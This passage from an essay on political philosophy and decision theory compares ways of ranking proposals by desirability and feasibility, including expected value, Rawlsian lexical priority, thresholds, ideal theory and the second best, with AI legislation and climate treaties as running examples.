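Multiplication has a further problem when the scores come from surveys, because the numbers on most survey scales only label an order. Suppose a panel rates two proposals from 1 to 5. The first gets 5 for desirability and 2 for feasibility, and the second gets 3 for both. The products are 10 and 9, so the first ranks higher. If the survey had numbered the same five feasibility answers from 0 to 4, the same responses would give feasibility scores of 1 and 2. The products would then be 5 and 6, and the second proposal would rank higher.

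This can happen with real data. Multiplying the two averages from the European survey puts global instruments (12.75) slightly ahead of a powerful AI Office (12.63). If the survey had numbered the probability answers from 0, the AI Office would have been ahead, 8.72 to 8.37.

Adding the scores avoids this problem, since renumbering from 0 lowers every total by the same amount. But stretching one of the scales can change the ranking. Scores of (5, 2) and (3, 3) give totals of 7 and 6. If the feasibility answers are numbered 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 instead of 1 to 5, the totals become 11 and 12, which reverses the order. People need to know where zero lies on each scale to multiply the scores, and how large a step on one scale is compared with a step on the other to add them, but labels such as "likely" and "desirable" don't provide either.

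Probabilities have a fixed zero, so asking experts for percentages would solve half the problem. To solve the other half, a researcher could ask for break-even chances. The senator may have no idea what number to give the strong bill, but if the weak bill has a 60 per cent chance of passing, she can try to say how low the strong bill's chance would have to fall before she stopped preferring it. Her answer may be rough, but it is about the choice she faces. If she says 15 per cent, and a defeat would do no harm, she is treating the strong bill as four times as good. Her staff put its chance at 12 per cent, so she should push the weak one.

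### Cowen's two voters

In *The Importance of Defining the Feasible Set* (2007), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that people who agree on both facts and values can still disagree about politics because they treat feasibility differently. He imagines a social democrat and a classical liberal, who wants a small government and a large role for markets, considering three societies. In the first, the oceans are full of lemonade and nothing is scarce. The second is a social democracy with relatively wise and benevolent rulers. The third is a classical liberal state that works as well as such states have worked in practice.

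A social democrat and a classical liberal may agree that the lemonade world would be best, the well-run social democracy next and the classical liberal state last. They may also agree that the order of feasibility is the reverse. Cowen gives two possible explanations for why they still favour different systems. The classical liberal may care more about feasibility, or he may be much more pessimistic than the social democrat about getting wise and benevolent rulers.

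To illustrate the first explanation, suppose both people give social democracy 9 out of 10 for desirability and 3 for feasibility, and classical liberalism 5 and 8. Each takes a weighted average of the two scores. Someone who puts 30 per cent of the weight on feasibility favours social democracy by 7.2 to 5.9, while someone who puts 60 per cent on it favours classical liberalism by 6.8 to 5.4. The ranking changes when feasibility has more than four-ninths of the weight, or about 44 per cent.

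Expected value leaves no room for this kind of disagreement, because two people who agree on the value and probability of every outcome, including failure, get the same ranking from it. They could still differ about how much risk to accept, but neither could simply choose to care less about probability. Under Cowen's second explanation, the two people would be disagreeing about a probability, which is a difficult question of fact. His claim that feasibility is a separate source of political disagreement therefore depends on whether probability can replace feasibility.

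Cowen says it cannot, and his most practical reason is that we have no scale of feasibility precise enough to multiply by anything. At best we have "broad brushstrokes of degree". This describes most political forecasts fairly, but break-even chances weaken the objection. If the break-even chance is 0.45, an estimate as rough as "probably less than one in three" is enough to decide whether to strike. Cowen's worry remains serious when the range of plausible chances includes the break-even chance, because then the calculation cannot settle the matter and a precise-looking answer would be misleading.

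He also argues that feasibility and probability are different things. A shopper with a fixed budget could buy many combinations of goods, all of them completely feasible, but if she is rational she will almost certainly not buy one far from the one she likes best. Such a purchase, like Estlund's chicken dance, is easy to do but very unlikely to happen. The example is an objection to measuring feasibility by the plain probability of an event, but not to Lawford-Smith's account, because the shopper would almost certainly succeed if she chose to buy fifty tins of beans.

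Cowen's other example is harder to answer in the same way. A coin, which he calls a two-sided die, has a one in two chance of landing on a given side, and an ordinary die has a one in six chance. He thinks every result is "outright feasible" in both cases. On Lawford-Smith's account, heads and a six are both feasible in the binary sense, but a six is less feasible than heads. Some people will find that an odd use of the word, but the difference in probability is what matters to someone who has to bet on one or the other, whatever we call it.

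Finally, Cowen doubts that anyone could write a formula covering both scales for a whole society. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individuals' rankings into a social ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, and Cowen fears that including feasibility would give us "Arrow's problem squared". Three years earlier, *How Do We Define the Feasible Set?* (Cowen 2004) was more hopeful. It pointed out that Arrow's result applies when we know only the order of people's preferences, and that even rough judgments of how much more feasible one option is than another add information. But information about feasibility does not help us compare one person's gains with another's, so his later caution seems right for groups. Arrow's problem does not arise for a single senator choosing by her own values, and for groups it would arise even if every option were certain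 to succeed, so it is a difficulty for measuring social desirability and not a special reason to avoid probabilities.

### Which question the ranking answers

Replacing feasibility with probability works less well for Cowen's own examples than for the strike. The strikers have a union that can act, so it makes sense to ask how likely the union is to succeed, but nobody can simply choose a social democracy with wise rulers. One voter's best action would hardly change the probability of getting one, so by her calculation nearly every grand political vision would be almost infeasible.

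Cowen considers asking what each person should advocate, given the benefits of a change, the person's chance of making a difference and the chance that the advice is wrong. He calls this practical advocacy and finds it inadequate because it ranks a person's statements rather than the policies themselves. It might favor false statements that have good effects. It might also favor the philosopher Robert Nozick promoting libertarianism and John Rawls promoting redistribution, if each had a good influence in his own area, without settling which of them was right.

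These are good objections for someone who wants to know which society is best. They matter less to the senator, who already has a view about which bill is better and wants to know which one to push. She should accept that her ranking applies only to her, since a party leader who values the bills exactly as she does may rightly rank them in the opposite order.

Cowen proposes a more orderly debate rather than a formula. People would state how much importance they give to feasibility, how feasible they think their own proposals are, and which outcomes they consider especially feasible or infeasible. They could then examine the evidence. To judge whether benevolent rulers are likely, for instance, they could study the conditions under which such rulers came to power in a broad range of democracies. Cowen says this would help determine the size of the "infeasibility penalty" on a vision that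 depends on them. He accepts that research cannot so easily settle how utopian people should be. His procedure can show where two people disagree, but a penalty that lowers an option's rank is itself an exchange rate, so they would still have to decide how large it should be.

### Indifference curves and the feasible set

Economists often draw trade-offs using indifference curves. Each curve joins combinations that are equally good, such as different mixtures of liberty and equality, and higher curves represent better combinations. The best available option is the point where a frontier of what people can achieve, like Wiens's, touches the highest curve. Brennan begins his paper with a passage from G. A. Cohen that uses this picture. In it, facts determine the feasible set but not the shape of the indifference curves.

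The strike can be plotted in the same way, with the size of the demand on one axis and the chance of winning it on the other. For risk-neutral workers who lose nothing by failing, a 10 per cent raise with a 0.9 chance lies on the same curve as a 20 per cent raise with a 0.45 chance, because both give an expected raise of 9 per cent. Suppose the union can demand any figure between 10 and 20 per cent, and its chance of success falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.3 as the demand rises. The frontier of these options touches the highest curve at a demand of 12.5 per cent, which has a 0.75 chance of success and an expected raise of 9.4 per cent. If failure costs workers the equivalent of a 10 per cent pay cut, however, 10 per cent becomes the best demand in the range.

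The same applies to the senator, who might do better with a bill of intermediate strength than with either of the two she is considering. People who rank options can only find the best of those they have thought to include.

Cohen's curves show how much of one value, such as justice, to give up for another, so they belong to desirability. The strikers' curves show how much desirability to give up for a better chance of success. In *Do Normative Facts Matter . . . to What Is Feasible?*, Brennan and Sayre-McCord use the frontier alone when the agent's choice decides the outcome, and recommend maximising expected value when it does not. Brennan also mentions an unresolved dispute about trade-offs between principles. Some philosophers think such trade-offs reduce all principles to a single master value, and others think they only set the terms on which people should exchange one principle for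 another. The union can use its curves without taking a side in this dispute.

### When being better makes an option more feasible

Brennan and Sayre-McCord argue that values and feasibility are connected, because how good an option is can affect what people are willing to do to get it. The curves might suggest instead that the two are independent.

Their main example comes from the philosopher John Broome's book *Climate Matters*. Greenhouse gas emissions are so wasteful that, in principle, the world could reduce them without making anyone worse off. For instance, people alive today could cut emissions and compensate themselves by leaving less of other resources to future generations. A fairer arrangement would have the better-off group make a real sacrifice. Broome thinks the fairer arrangement is better, but he recommends starting with the one that needs no sacrifice and leaving the fairer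 distribution for later, because governments are very unwilling to impose sacrifices on their people.

Brennan and Sayre-McCord reply that the later step would be harder than taking the fair option now. Suppose the better-off group has a well-being of 100 today, and would have 110 under the arrangement without sacrifice and 95 under the fair one. Moving to the fair arrangement now would lower the group's well-being by 5. If the group first took the gain, the same move would lower it by 15. So if the fair arrangement is out of reach today, it will probably be even further out of reach after the gain.

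They also think Broome overlooks an advantage of the fair arrangement, which is that people may support it because it is fair. Many voters care about doing the right thing, and voting is a cheap way to act on that concern. Suppose a climate policy would cost a voter 5,000 dollars a year and her vote has a one in a million chance of deciding the election. The expected cost of voting for the policy is half a cent, whereas giving 5,000 dollars to charity would cost her the whole sum. People also feel guilty when they act wrongly and want others to think well of them, and some refuse to consider certain acts. Moral arguments can also change people's minds, whereas arguments about taste seldom do.

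Brennan and Sayre-McCord go further and claim that feasibility depends on the moral facts themselves, as well as on people's beliefs about them. Anyone who thinks her moral judgments are justified must think that they respond in some way to the truth. Since her judgments affect what she does, she must also think that the truth affects what is feasible. Brennan and Sayre-McCord admit that this argument will not persuade people who reject moral facts. Ranking proposals does not require this conclusion. To estimate how voters will react to the strong bill, the senator only has to know what they believe and whether good arguments could change it.

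The weaker claim has practical consequences. If the senator's staff estimated the strong bill's chance at 12 per cent by counting which groups would gain or lose money, they may have left out voters who would support it because they thought it right. Suppose a public campaign on the bill's merits could raise its chance to 16 per cent. The bill would then need to be only 3.75 times as good as the weak one, instead of five times. The bill's merits affect both how much good it would do if it passed and how likely it is to pass, so the formula should include both effects, and doing so is not double counting.

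This is consistent with Gilabert's advice to keep feasibility free of value judgments. He objects to changing what counts as feasible according to what is at stake, for example by accepting a lower probability as "feasible" when the goal is important. Brennan and Sayre-McCord are talking about causes, and the resulting probability is still descriptive.

They do not claim that the fair climate arrangement is feasible, or even reasonably likely. They note that many people have terribly mistaken moral views, which also affect what is feasible, and that money, power, greed and fear may matter far more than moral judgment. A campaign's supporters are usually the people most convinced of its merits, so they are the most likely to overestimate how far those merits will persuade others. The senator should look for polling on the strong bill before she moves from 12 per cent to 16.

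## Lexical priority: Rawls's five regimes and the climate treaty

Under lexical priority, one scale determines the ranking and the other only breaks ties, so people do not have to decide how much desirability to give up for a better chance of success.

The name is short for "lexicographical" and refers to the order of words in a dictionary. "Bat" comes before "cab" because b comes before c, whatever the later letters are. The second letter matters only when the first letters match, as in "bat" and "bee". If desirability comes first, option X ranks above option Y if and only if

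D(X) > D(Y), or D(X) = D(Y) and F(X) > F(Y)

Here D is desirability and F is feasibility in the scalar sense. Swapping the two letters gives the rule that puts feasibility first.

Whenever one option dominates another, lexical priority ranks them the same way. It also ranks the pairs that dominance leaves unranked, using only the order of the options on each scale, so the senator doesn't have to know how much better the strong bill is. If desirability comes first, she should push the strong bill whether its chance of passing is 12 per cent or one in a million. If feasibility comes first, doing nothing ranks above both bills, because it is certain to succeed.

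### Rawls's case for putting liberty first

The best-known defence of lexical priority is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999), first published in 1971. Rawls proposes two principles of justice. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote. The second permits economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities benefit the worst-off group as much as possible. A society must satisfy the first principle before it turns to the second, so it may not give up equal liberties for higher incomes.

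Both of Rawls's principles concern desirability, but his reasons for using a lexical order, and his doubts about it, still apply to ranking desirability against feasibility.

One reason is that a lexical order avoids balancing by settling in advance which principle comes first. Rawls considers a view that has two principles, to produce as much satisfaction as possible and to distribute it equally, but no rule for weighing them against each other. Two people could accept both principles and still draw different indifference curves, and neither would have any further argument to offer the other. Rawls calls a conception of justice that lacks such a rule "half a conception".

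Rawls defends putting liberty first with a thought experiment, the original position, in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. They know that they may have religious or moral commitments, but not which ones, so they would not risk losing the freedom to practise their religion for a higher income. They also want to remain free to change their aims later. Rawls adds an argument about self-respect. If people's status depended on income, one person could rise only if another fell, but equal liberties can give everyone the same status.

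The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that Rawls had not explained well enough why people in the original position would give liberty priority. Rawls (1981), in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, accepted the criticism and rested the priority on an idea of citizens as free and equal persons. On his account, a government may not take the vote away from a group because its members would block policies needed for economic growth, even if the growth would make them better off. It may restrict a basic liberty only to protect other basic liberties. It may still regulate how people use their liberties, for instance with rules of debate, since not everyone can speak at once.

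The priority holds only under "reasonably favorable conditions", by which Rawls means that a society's culture, wealth and experience of running institutions would allow it to establish the liberties if the political will existed. A government's own unwillingness therefore does not excuse it from the requirement. Unwillingness is also no excuse on Lawford-Smith's account of feasibility.

Rawls also saw the rule's main weakness, which is that if a principle can never be fully satisfied, the ones after it never count. If the first principle were to maximise total satisfaction, for example, there would always be a little more to gain. Equal liberty can come first because a society can achieve it and move on to the next principle. Rawls wanted a short list of basic liberties because a longer one would bring back the balancing he hoped to avoid.

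Desirability is more like total satisfaction than the right to vote, because one proposal is nearly always at least slightly better than another. Avoiding catastrophe, which some people would rank first when judging AI proposals, raises the same problem if every small reduction in risk counts. Rawls says that a lexical order "cannot be strictly correct" in general, although it may be a good approximation in special conditions.

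### Desirability first: the five regimes

Gilabert uses Rawls's theory to show how desirability and feasibility can be assessed in sequence. Rawls compared five regimes, or kinds of political and economic system, and asked which would satisfy his two principles if they worked as designed.

| Regime | How it works | Rawls's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Laissez-faire capitalism | Markets pursue efficiency and growth, with a low social minimum | Unjust: opportunities and political influence are too unequal |
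| Welfare-state capitalism | Markets and welfare benefits, with most productive wealth in few hands | Unjust: a small group controls the economy and much of politics |
| State socialism with a command economy | A single party directs the economy through a central plan | Unjust: it violates basic liberties |
| Property-owning democracy | Private ownership, with capital and education spread widely from the start | Just |
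| Liberal socialism | Society owns the means of production, but firms compete in markets and parties in elections | Just |

On Gilabert's reading, the first three regimes fail mainly on desirability, and the choice between the other two then depends on scalar feasibility. He thinks Americans are more likely to embrace property-owning democracy, so its advocates in the United States should pursue it. Rawls also thought this choice should depend on each country's history and political traditions.

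This order ignores how feasible the rejected regimes are. Suppose Americans' chance of success, if they tried, would be 3 per cent for property-owning democracy, 1 per cent for liberal socialism and 50 per cent for a more generous welfare state. The rule selects property-owning democracy, and would do so even if the welfare state were certain to succeed. A trade-off might also select property-owning democracy, but only if it were much better than the welfare state.

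The method also depends on a tie between the last two regimes, which some of Rawls's readers dispute. Jacobin's *John Rawls, Socialist?* (2018) reviews a book by William Edmundson, who argues that Rawls's neutrality is misleading and that his mature theory favours socialism. If Edmundson is right, liberal socialism wins on desirability. American political culture, the feasibility consideration that had decided the choice, then has no effect on it, even if liberal socialism is only slightly more just.

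Whether there is a tie also depends on how finely people describe the options. O'Neill (2022), in *Social Justice and Economic Systems*, objects that Rawls chooses between the two regimes by who owns productive assets and neglects who has power inside firms. Either form of ownership can be combined with top-down firms or with firms in which workers share in decisions, which makes four regimes. O'Neill thinks people's daily lives would differ more between the two kinds of firm than between the two kinds of ownership. He also argues that justice requires workplace democracy. If so, both regimes with top-down firms fail on desirability, and only the two with workplace democracy need to be compared on feasibility.

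Rawls's verdicts assume that each regime works as designed. But O'Neill, quoting Rawls's own warning, points out that institutions can create interests that make a regime work very differently from its description. If the owners in a property-owning democracy gradually rebuilt large fortunes and used them to buy political influence, the regime would be unstable. Gilabert counts stability as part of feasibility when he compares institutions, so under this rule stability could only break a tie. A perfectly just regime that would probably collapse within ten years would rank above a slightly less just one that would last for a century.

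### Feasibility first: the climate treaty

In *Rawls's Realistic Utopianism*, Pasquali (2009) describes utopian theories as giving priority to desirability and realist theories as giving it to feasibility. Rawls refused to rank the two and looked for a middle position, and Pasquali thinks this left his later work ambiguous. The legal scholars Eric Posner and David Weisbach take a much clearer realist position on climate change.

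Posner and Weisbach (2013), in *International Paretianism*, argue that a climate treaty must advance the interests of every state that joins it, as each state judges them, compared with having no treaty. The name refers to a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. They acknowledge that this requirement rules out nearly all the major proposals. They want negotiators to stop trying to right past wrongs or redistribute wealth through the treaty, and to look for one that states will join because they expect to gain.

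Suppose a cut in emissions would cost a rich country 20 and be worth 100 to a poor country threatened by floods. A treaty that simply requires the cut fails the test, because the rich country would lose by signing. If the poor country pays the rich one 25, the rich country gains 5 and the poor one gains 75, so both have a reason to sign. A payment of 40 also passes, and negotiators can take into account that 25 is fairer. But a treaty that makes the rich country pay for its past emissions fails the test, however fair it is.

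Posner and Weisbach use a threshold rule, which drops every option below a set level on one scale and then picks the best of the rest on the other. Strict lexical priority would instead choose whichever treaty states were most likely to sign, perhaps one with no obligations. Kim (2019), in *An extension of Rawls's theory of justice for climate change*, describes the second step as choosing the treaty that maximises welfare across countries and generations. Kim finds it hard to see a theoretical reason for taking the status quo as the baseline. There is a practical reason, since a state keeps the status quo if negotiations fail, but this does not make it a fair starting point.

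The philosopher Simon Caney accepts that a treaty has to be one that countries are willing to join, but objects to this version of the limit. As Posner reports the objection in *Response to Simon Caney on feasibility and climate change justice*, if a government refuses a fair but costly treaty because its voters would punish it for complying, the voters have a duty not to punish it and should make it act morally. Posner replies that voters do not recognise such a duty, so the treaty is no closer. He says Caney has watered down the feasibility constraint "beyond recognition", and cites the EU's retreat from some of its climate rules as evidence that feasibility has to come first.

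Caney and Posner can both be right, because they are talking about different agents. The voters could stop punishing the government if they chose to, so the fair treaty may be feasible for them, and Caney can blame them for blocking it. A diplomat cannot change the voters' minds during a negotiation and should expect them to resist. But public opinion is a soft constraint, and Posner treats it as fixed. The EU's retreat is evidence that costly climate rules are hard to keep, but a fair treaty may still be worth trying for.

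### What the treaty test misses

Budolfson (2021), in *Political Realism, Feasibility Wedges, and Opportunities for Collective Action on Climate Change*, attacks the realist argument from another direction. Realists argue that nations act only in the interests of their current citizens, and that large emissions cuts would make the current citizens of many rich countries much worse off unless someone compensated them. They conclude that the best feasible treaty must include compensation. Budolfson replies that this does not follow, even if nations are as selfish as realists assume, because a nation's interests depend on what other nations do.

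The rich country that would lose 20 by cutting its emissions does better by joining if members impose tariffs that would cost it 30 for staying out. It ends up worse off than it would be without a treaty, so the treaty fails Posner and Weisbach's test, but a selfish government would still sign. Budolfson discusses a treaty of this kind, in which members tax emissions and may put tariffs on countries that do not comply. The economists Joseph Stiglitz and William Nordhaus have made similar proposals. The feasibility of such a treaty also depends on whether enough countries are willing to impose the tariffs, which may hurt their own consumers.

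The test can also accept treaties that states would refuse to sign, as well as reject treaties that they would sign. Budolfson notes that a country may refuse a payment that would make it better off in order to demand a larger one, because everyone knows that a large country can hold up the whole agreement.

He also doubts that any treaty of the kind Posner and Weisbach describe exists. In Nordhaus's economic model, the best global carbon tax lowers output in every region until nearly 2100. If the treaty would cost the rich country 20 and the poor one 5 over the coming decades, they lose 25 in total, so no payment between them can leave both better off. Governments might instead follow Broome and compensate people now at the expense of richer people in the future. But then nearly every rich country could compensate its own citizens this way, so poor countries would not have to pay rich ones.

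Lefkowitz (2023), in *Political Feasibility and a Global Climate Treaty*, defends the test by arguing that states have very little altruism towards foreigners. He responds to the objections that the treaty is either economically infeasible or needs no payments from poor to rich, and that poor states would reject such payments as unjust. The second objection matters for any rule that puts feasibility first. If poor states would reject a treaty because it was unfair, its unfairness would make it less feasible, and negotiators would have to consider fairness from the start.

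Other researchers want assessments of climate policy to do this routinely. In *Justice can and should become a part of feasibility assessments*, Sevekari, Brown and colleagues (2025) criticise the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, for not separating what can be done from what should be done. They propose checking each policy against practical constraints and three kinds of justice: whether it recognises that some groups are more vulnerable than others, whether affected people have a say, and whether it shares benefits and burdens fairly.

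One of their examples is the French carbon tax. The Yellow Vest protests against it and rising fuel prices were also a response to unemployment and the abolition of the wealth tax, which made the burden seem unjust. Anyone who assessed only the tax's design and its place in existing law would have missed this. Sevekari and colleagues also argue that present constraints are not neutral, because fossil fuel companies and other powerful groups helped create them. Assessors who take those constraints for granted will tend to recommend the least unjust of the options that such groups allow.

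The causal part of their argument is convincing. If an unfair tax provokes protests that could lead to its repeal, it is less feasible. But counting a policy as less feasible simply because it is unjust would penalise it twice. In a trade-off, this would give justice extra weight. In a ranking that puts feasibility first, the effect would be much greater, because justice would help determine the main ranking instead of only breaking ties in feasibility. People who want justice to have that role can make this explicit by requiring a minimum level of justice as well as a minimum chance of success.

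### A tie-breaker that almost never counts

Lexical priority uses the second scale only to break ties on the first, and ties become rarer as measurement becomes finer. If every score is equally likely and two proposals' scores are unrelated, they tie one time in five on a five-point scale and one time in a hundred on a hundred-point scale. If the first scale registers every difference, the second almost never affects the ranking.

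The European survey has this problem even with only 22 experts. No two of its six policy statements had the same average desirability, so a desirability-first ranking depends only on desirability and puts global instruments at the top. No two had the same average probability either, so a probability-first ranking depends only on probability and puts a powerful AI Office at the top. With desirability first, public digital infrastructure ranks above the more probable AI Office because of a 0.04-point gap in average desirability, which one expert could have closed with a different rating.

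A single score can sometimes reproduce a lexical ranking. If both scales use whole numbers from 0 to 10, a desirability-first ranking is the same as a ranking by

11 × D + F

If scores are whole numbers and desirability counts 11 times as much as feasibility, one more point of desirability adds 11 to the total. The largest possible gap in feasibility is 10, so feasibility can never reverse an order set by desirability. If scores have one decimal place, desirability must count for more than 100 times as much as feasibility, and each further decimal place multiplies the required weight by ten. If scores can be any real numbers, no weight is large enough.

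Rawls mentions that no continuous function can represent a lexical order, and the economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that no real-valued function at all can represent one on two continuous scales. Suppose a formula did give every pair of scores a number, with higher numbers for higher-ranked options. At each level of desirability, the numbers for the least and most feasible options would mark the ends of an interval. These intervals could not overlap, because every option at a higher level ranks above every option at a lower one. Every interval contains a fraction, so each level would have a fraction to itself. But a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions, so no such formula exists.

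This shows that lexical priority is more extreme than a trade-off that values desirability very highly. Anyone can still rank a short list of bills, because a finite list can always be numbered from worst to best. Lexical priority also makes the ranking sensitive to tiny errors in desirability scores. A bill that scores 5 for desirability and 10 for feasibility ranks below one that scores 5.001 and 0. If the second bill's true desirability is 5, the ranking reverses.

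### Ignoring small gaps

An obvious fix is to treat small gaps on the first scale as ties. Suppose the senator scores three bills for desirability and feasibility: A (1, 3), B (2, 2) and C (3, 1). She puts desirability first but ignores gaps of 1 because her scores are not that precise.

A and B are one point apart on desirability, so she treats them as tied and prefers A, which is more feasible. B and C are also one point apart, so she prefers B for the same reason. But C is two points more desirable than A, a gap too large to treat as a tie, so she prefers C to A. Her preferences form a cycle, so no bill is best.

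If she compares two bills and then compares the winner with the third, the bill she considers last always wins, so whoever sets the order of discussion can choose the winning bill. If she starts with A and B, she ends with C; if she starts with B and C, she ends with A; and if she starts with A and C, she ends with B.

The same thing can happen with real data. Suppose someone ranks the European statements by desirability but ignores gaps of up to 0.45, which is close to the margin of error for the panel's average on global instruments, and lets probability decide those cases. Public infrastructure beats global instruments, because the desirability gap is 0.43 and the experts thought public infrastructure more probable. The AI Office beats public infrastructure in the same way, with a gap of 0.04. But global instruments beat the AI Office, because their desirability gap of 0.47 is too large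 to ignore. Each of the other three statements also loses to at least one rival, so the rule has no winner.

This happens because small gaps add up. A can be close to B and B close to C without A being close to C, so counting close options as ties does not sort them into groups.

### Bands and thresholds

The senator can instead divide the desirability scale into fixed bands in advance, rank the bills by band, and use feasibility only within a band. Two bills in the same band as a third are always in the same band as each other, so cycles cannot occur. She should then break any remaining ties by exact desirability score. Otherwise she might fail to rank a bill above one it dominates when the two are in the same band and equally feasible.

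But the result then depends on where the bands of scores begin and end. If 1 and 2 count as low and 3 as high, C comes first, followed by A and B. If 1 counts as low and 2 and 3 as high, B comes first, followed by C and A. If all three scores are in one band, A comes first. The senator can make any of the three bills win by moving the edges of the bands, without changing her mind about any bill.

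In the European survey, a top desirability band that starts at 4.0 contains global instruments and citizen panels, and global instruments rank first because the experts thought them more probable. If the band starts at 3.9, it also contains public infrastructure and the AI Office, and the AI Office ranks first. With an edge at 4.0, a proposal rated 3.99 ranks below one rated 4.00 no matter how much more feasible it is, while proposals rated 4.00 and 4.99 count as equally desirable.

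A threshold rule is the simplest kind of band, with one edge on the first scale. Rawls's regimes fit a rule with a minimum for desirability, since a regime's feasibility counts only if the regime is just. The climate treaty fits a rule with a minimum for feasibility. If the senator picks the most desirable bill with at least a 10 per cent chance of passing, she chooses the strong one, but raising the minimum to 15 per cent makes her choose the weak one. A minimum just above zero would be equivalent to the binary test of feasibility.

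Gilabert advises against a fixed threshold as a general policy but allows that one may make sense in a particular context. His example is Rawls's assumption that resources are only moderately scarce. Extreme scarcity has existed and could return, perhaps through climate change, but Rawls can treat moderate scarcity as given for modern societies in the foreseeable future.

The senator might want to accept a lower chance of passing for a better bill. She could require a 60 per cent chance for a bill as good as the weak one, 30 per cent for a bill twice as good and 12 per cent for a bill five times as good. These are the break-even chances of the expected-value formula when failure is no worse than not trying. A threshold that falls as bills get better is a trade-off between desirability and feasibility. To set it, she would have to know how much better each bill is, which lexical priority was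 supposed to make unnecessary.

A fixed threshold is easier to defend when it marks a real difference. Rawls's first principle has such a threshold, because a citizen either has an equal right to vote or does not. Posner and Weisbach also chose a threshold that looks natural, between gaining and losing from a treaty, but Budolfson's tariffs show that it does not separate the treaties states would sign from those they would reject. A threshold at a 10 per cent chance of passing is harder to defend, because nothing special happens to a bill when its chance rises from 9 to 11 per cent.

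If the threshold has no natural cutoff, the senator can still check how far it would have to move to change her choice. The strong bill wins at any minimum up to 12 per cent, and the weak bill wins at any higher minimum up to 60. If her staff's estimate of 12 per cent could be wrong by three points either way, forecasting error could change her choice at a minimum of 10 per cent. It would not change her choice at a minimum of 5 or 30 per cent, but she would still need a reason for choosing one of these minimums over the other.

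## Ideal and non-ideal theory: a small reform now or the best arrangement later

The senator has so far compared only bills she could push this year. She could instead work out the best possible law on AI first, then ask which bill would bring the country closer to it. Political philosophers disagree about whether people need to know the best arrangement before they can rank the available ones. Rawls thought they did, because non-ideal theory has no objective until people have identified the ideal, at least in outline.

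An ideal might help in two ways. People could judge other arrangements by how far they fall short of it, and they could choose reforms that lead towards it in the long term. A person who rejects the first use can still accept the second.

### Comparing two mountains

Sen (2008), in *The Idea of Justice*, rejects the ideal arrangement as a yardstick, arguing that people can generally compare two arrangements without bringing in a third that happens to be best. Someone can prefer a Picasso to a Dalí without an opinion about the perfect picture. When Sen was writing, more than 40 million Americans had no medical insurance. Solving that problem alone would have made the United States more just, though still far from perfectly just. openDemocracy's *amartya sen and idea of justice* retells his best-known example, that we can find out whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley without knowing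 that Everest is higher than both.

Sen also thinks that knowing the best arrangement is not enough to rank the others. A person who prefers red wine to white may prefer either to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is closer to red than white wine is. Kamm notes in *Sen on Justice and Rights* that Sen does not demand a complete ranking and is willing to answer some comparative questions while leaving others open. Dominance similarly ranks some pairs of proposals and leaves others unranked.

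Gilabert replies that the wine example is less convincing once people ask why the ideal is ideal. The principles behind an ideal determine which similarities matter, and for wine a consistent taste may matter more than colour. Closeness to the ideal is then a sensible measure, but the ideal itself seems unnecessary because the principles can rank the options without it. If the ideal is a country in which AI systems cause no deaths, and distance from it is the number of deaths, a law that prevents 50 deaths comes closer than one that prevents 20. But people could rank the two laws just by counting deaths. An ideal would be indispensable if the best amount of something lay in the middle of a scale. For example, nobody can say whether 17 or 24 degrees is better for a room without knowing the best temperature, but principles of justice rarely, if ever, work like this.

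Valentini (2012), in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, observes that even most of Rawls's defenders accept that the ideal is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparisons. Some of them want the ideal for another purpose. Estlund (2016), in *Just and Juster*, grants that people choosing among real alternatives need only rank them from less to more just, but asks whether that is all we want from a theory of justice. We may also want to know how unjust our society is. That is reasonable to want, but it doesn't affect the ranking. If the senator learns that both her bills fall far short of the ideal, that doesn't change which one is better.

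An ideal can still help the senator find a mistake. If her criteria rank another law above the one she considers perfect, she has to revise either the criteria or the ideal. But she could test her criteria equally well on an obviously terrible law or on real past laws.

### The second best

An arrangement that shares more features with the ideal can be worse than one that shares fewer. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a version of this in 1956, known as the theory of the second best. A fully efficient economy has to meet several conditions. If it cannot meet one of them, meeting all the others is not generally the best policy and can make things worse.

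Suppose people will buy 20 − p thousand tins of paint at a price of p dollars a tin. Each tin costs 4 dollars to make and causes 8 dollars of damage to a river. Full efficiency requires both competition, which brings the price down to the cost, and a tax of 8 dollars a tin, which adds the damage to the cost. The table gives the number of tins sold and the net benefit, which is what the paint is worth to buyers minus the costs of production and damage.

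| | No pollution tax | Tax of 8 dollars a tin |
|---|---|---|
| One firm | 8,000 tins, benefit 32,000 dollars | 4,000 tins, benefit 24,000 dollars |
| Competing firms | 16,000 tins, benefit 0 | 8,000 tins, benefit 32,000 dollars |

A firm without competitors makes the most profit by charging 12 dollars and selling 8,000 tins, which happens to be the efficient number. If the government breaks up the firm but can't pass the tax, sales double and the extra damage cancels the whole benefit. If it passes the tax but leaves the firm alone, sales fall below the efficient number. Both reforms are part of the ideal arrangement, but either one alone makes things worse.

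Partial reform can backfire, but the theorem doesn't imply that it always does. If each tin did only 2 dollars' worth of damage, competition alone would raise the benefit from 80,000 to 96,000 dollars. People have to work out the effects of each partial reform, because they can't infer them from its place in the ideal.

Desirability scores have the same problem, because how good a proposal would be depends on what else is in place. The strong bill's safety tests might prevent disasters if the testers were competent, but incompetent testers could certify dangerous systems and falsely reassure the public. Uuk and colleagues told the experts they surveyed to assume competent regulators, so the ratings may not hold in a country without them.

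The best available option can be further from the present than the ideal is. Ronzoni (2018), in *On Being Radical for Non-Ideal Reasons*, imagines someone whose ideal is a social democracy that balances equality against market freedom. Suppose this balance never lasts, because market forces always escape democratic control eventually. Ronzoni points out that this person might then have reason to restrict markets more than the ideal does, giving up some freedom to protect equality, instead of settling for milder reforms as usually advised.

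In reply to a reader, Ronzoni gives a second example. The ideal might be that parents divide childcare freely, without pressure from gender norms. If those norms always distort the choice, a compulsory equal division might be better than the status quo, despite the loss of freedom. She warns against assuming that a compromise must be a smaller change. But she does not claim that the radical option is always right, and she agrees with readers who said that its chance of success matters.

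### The route to the summit

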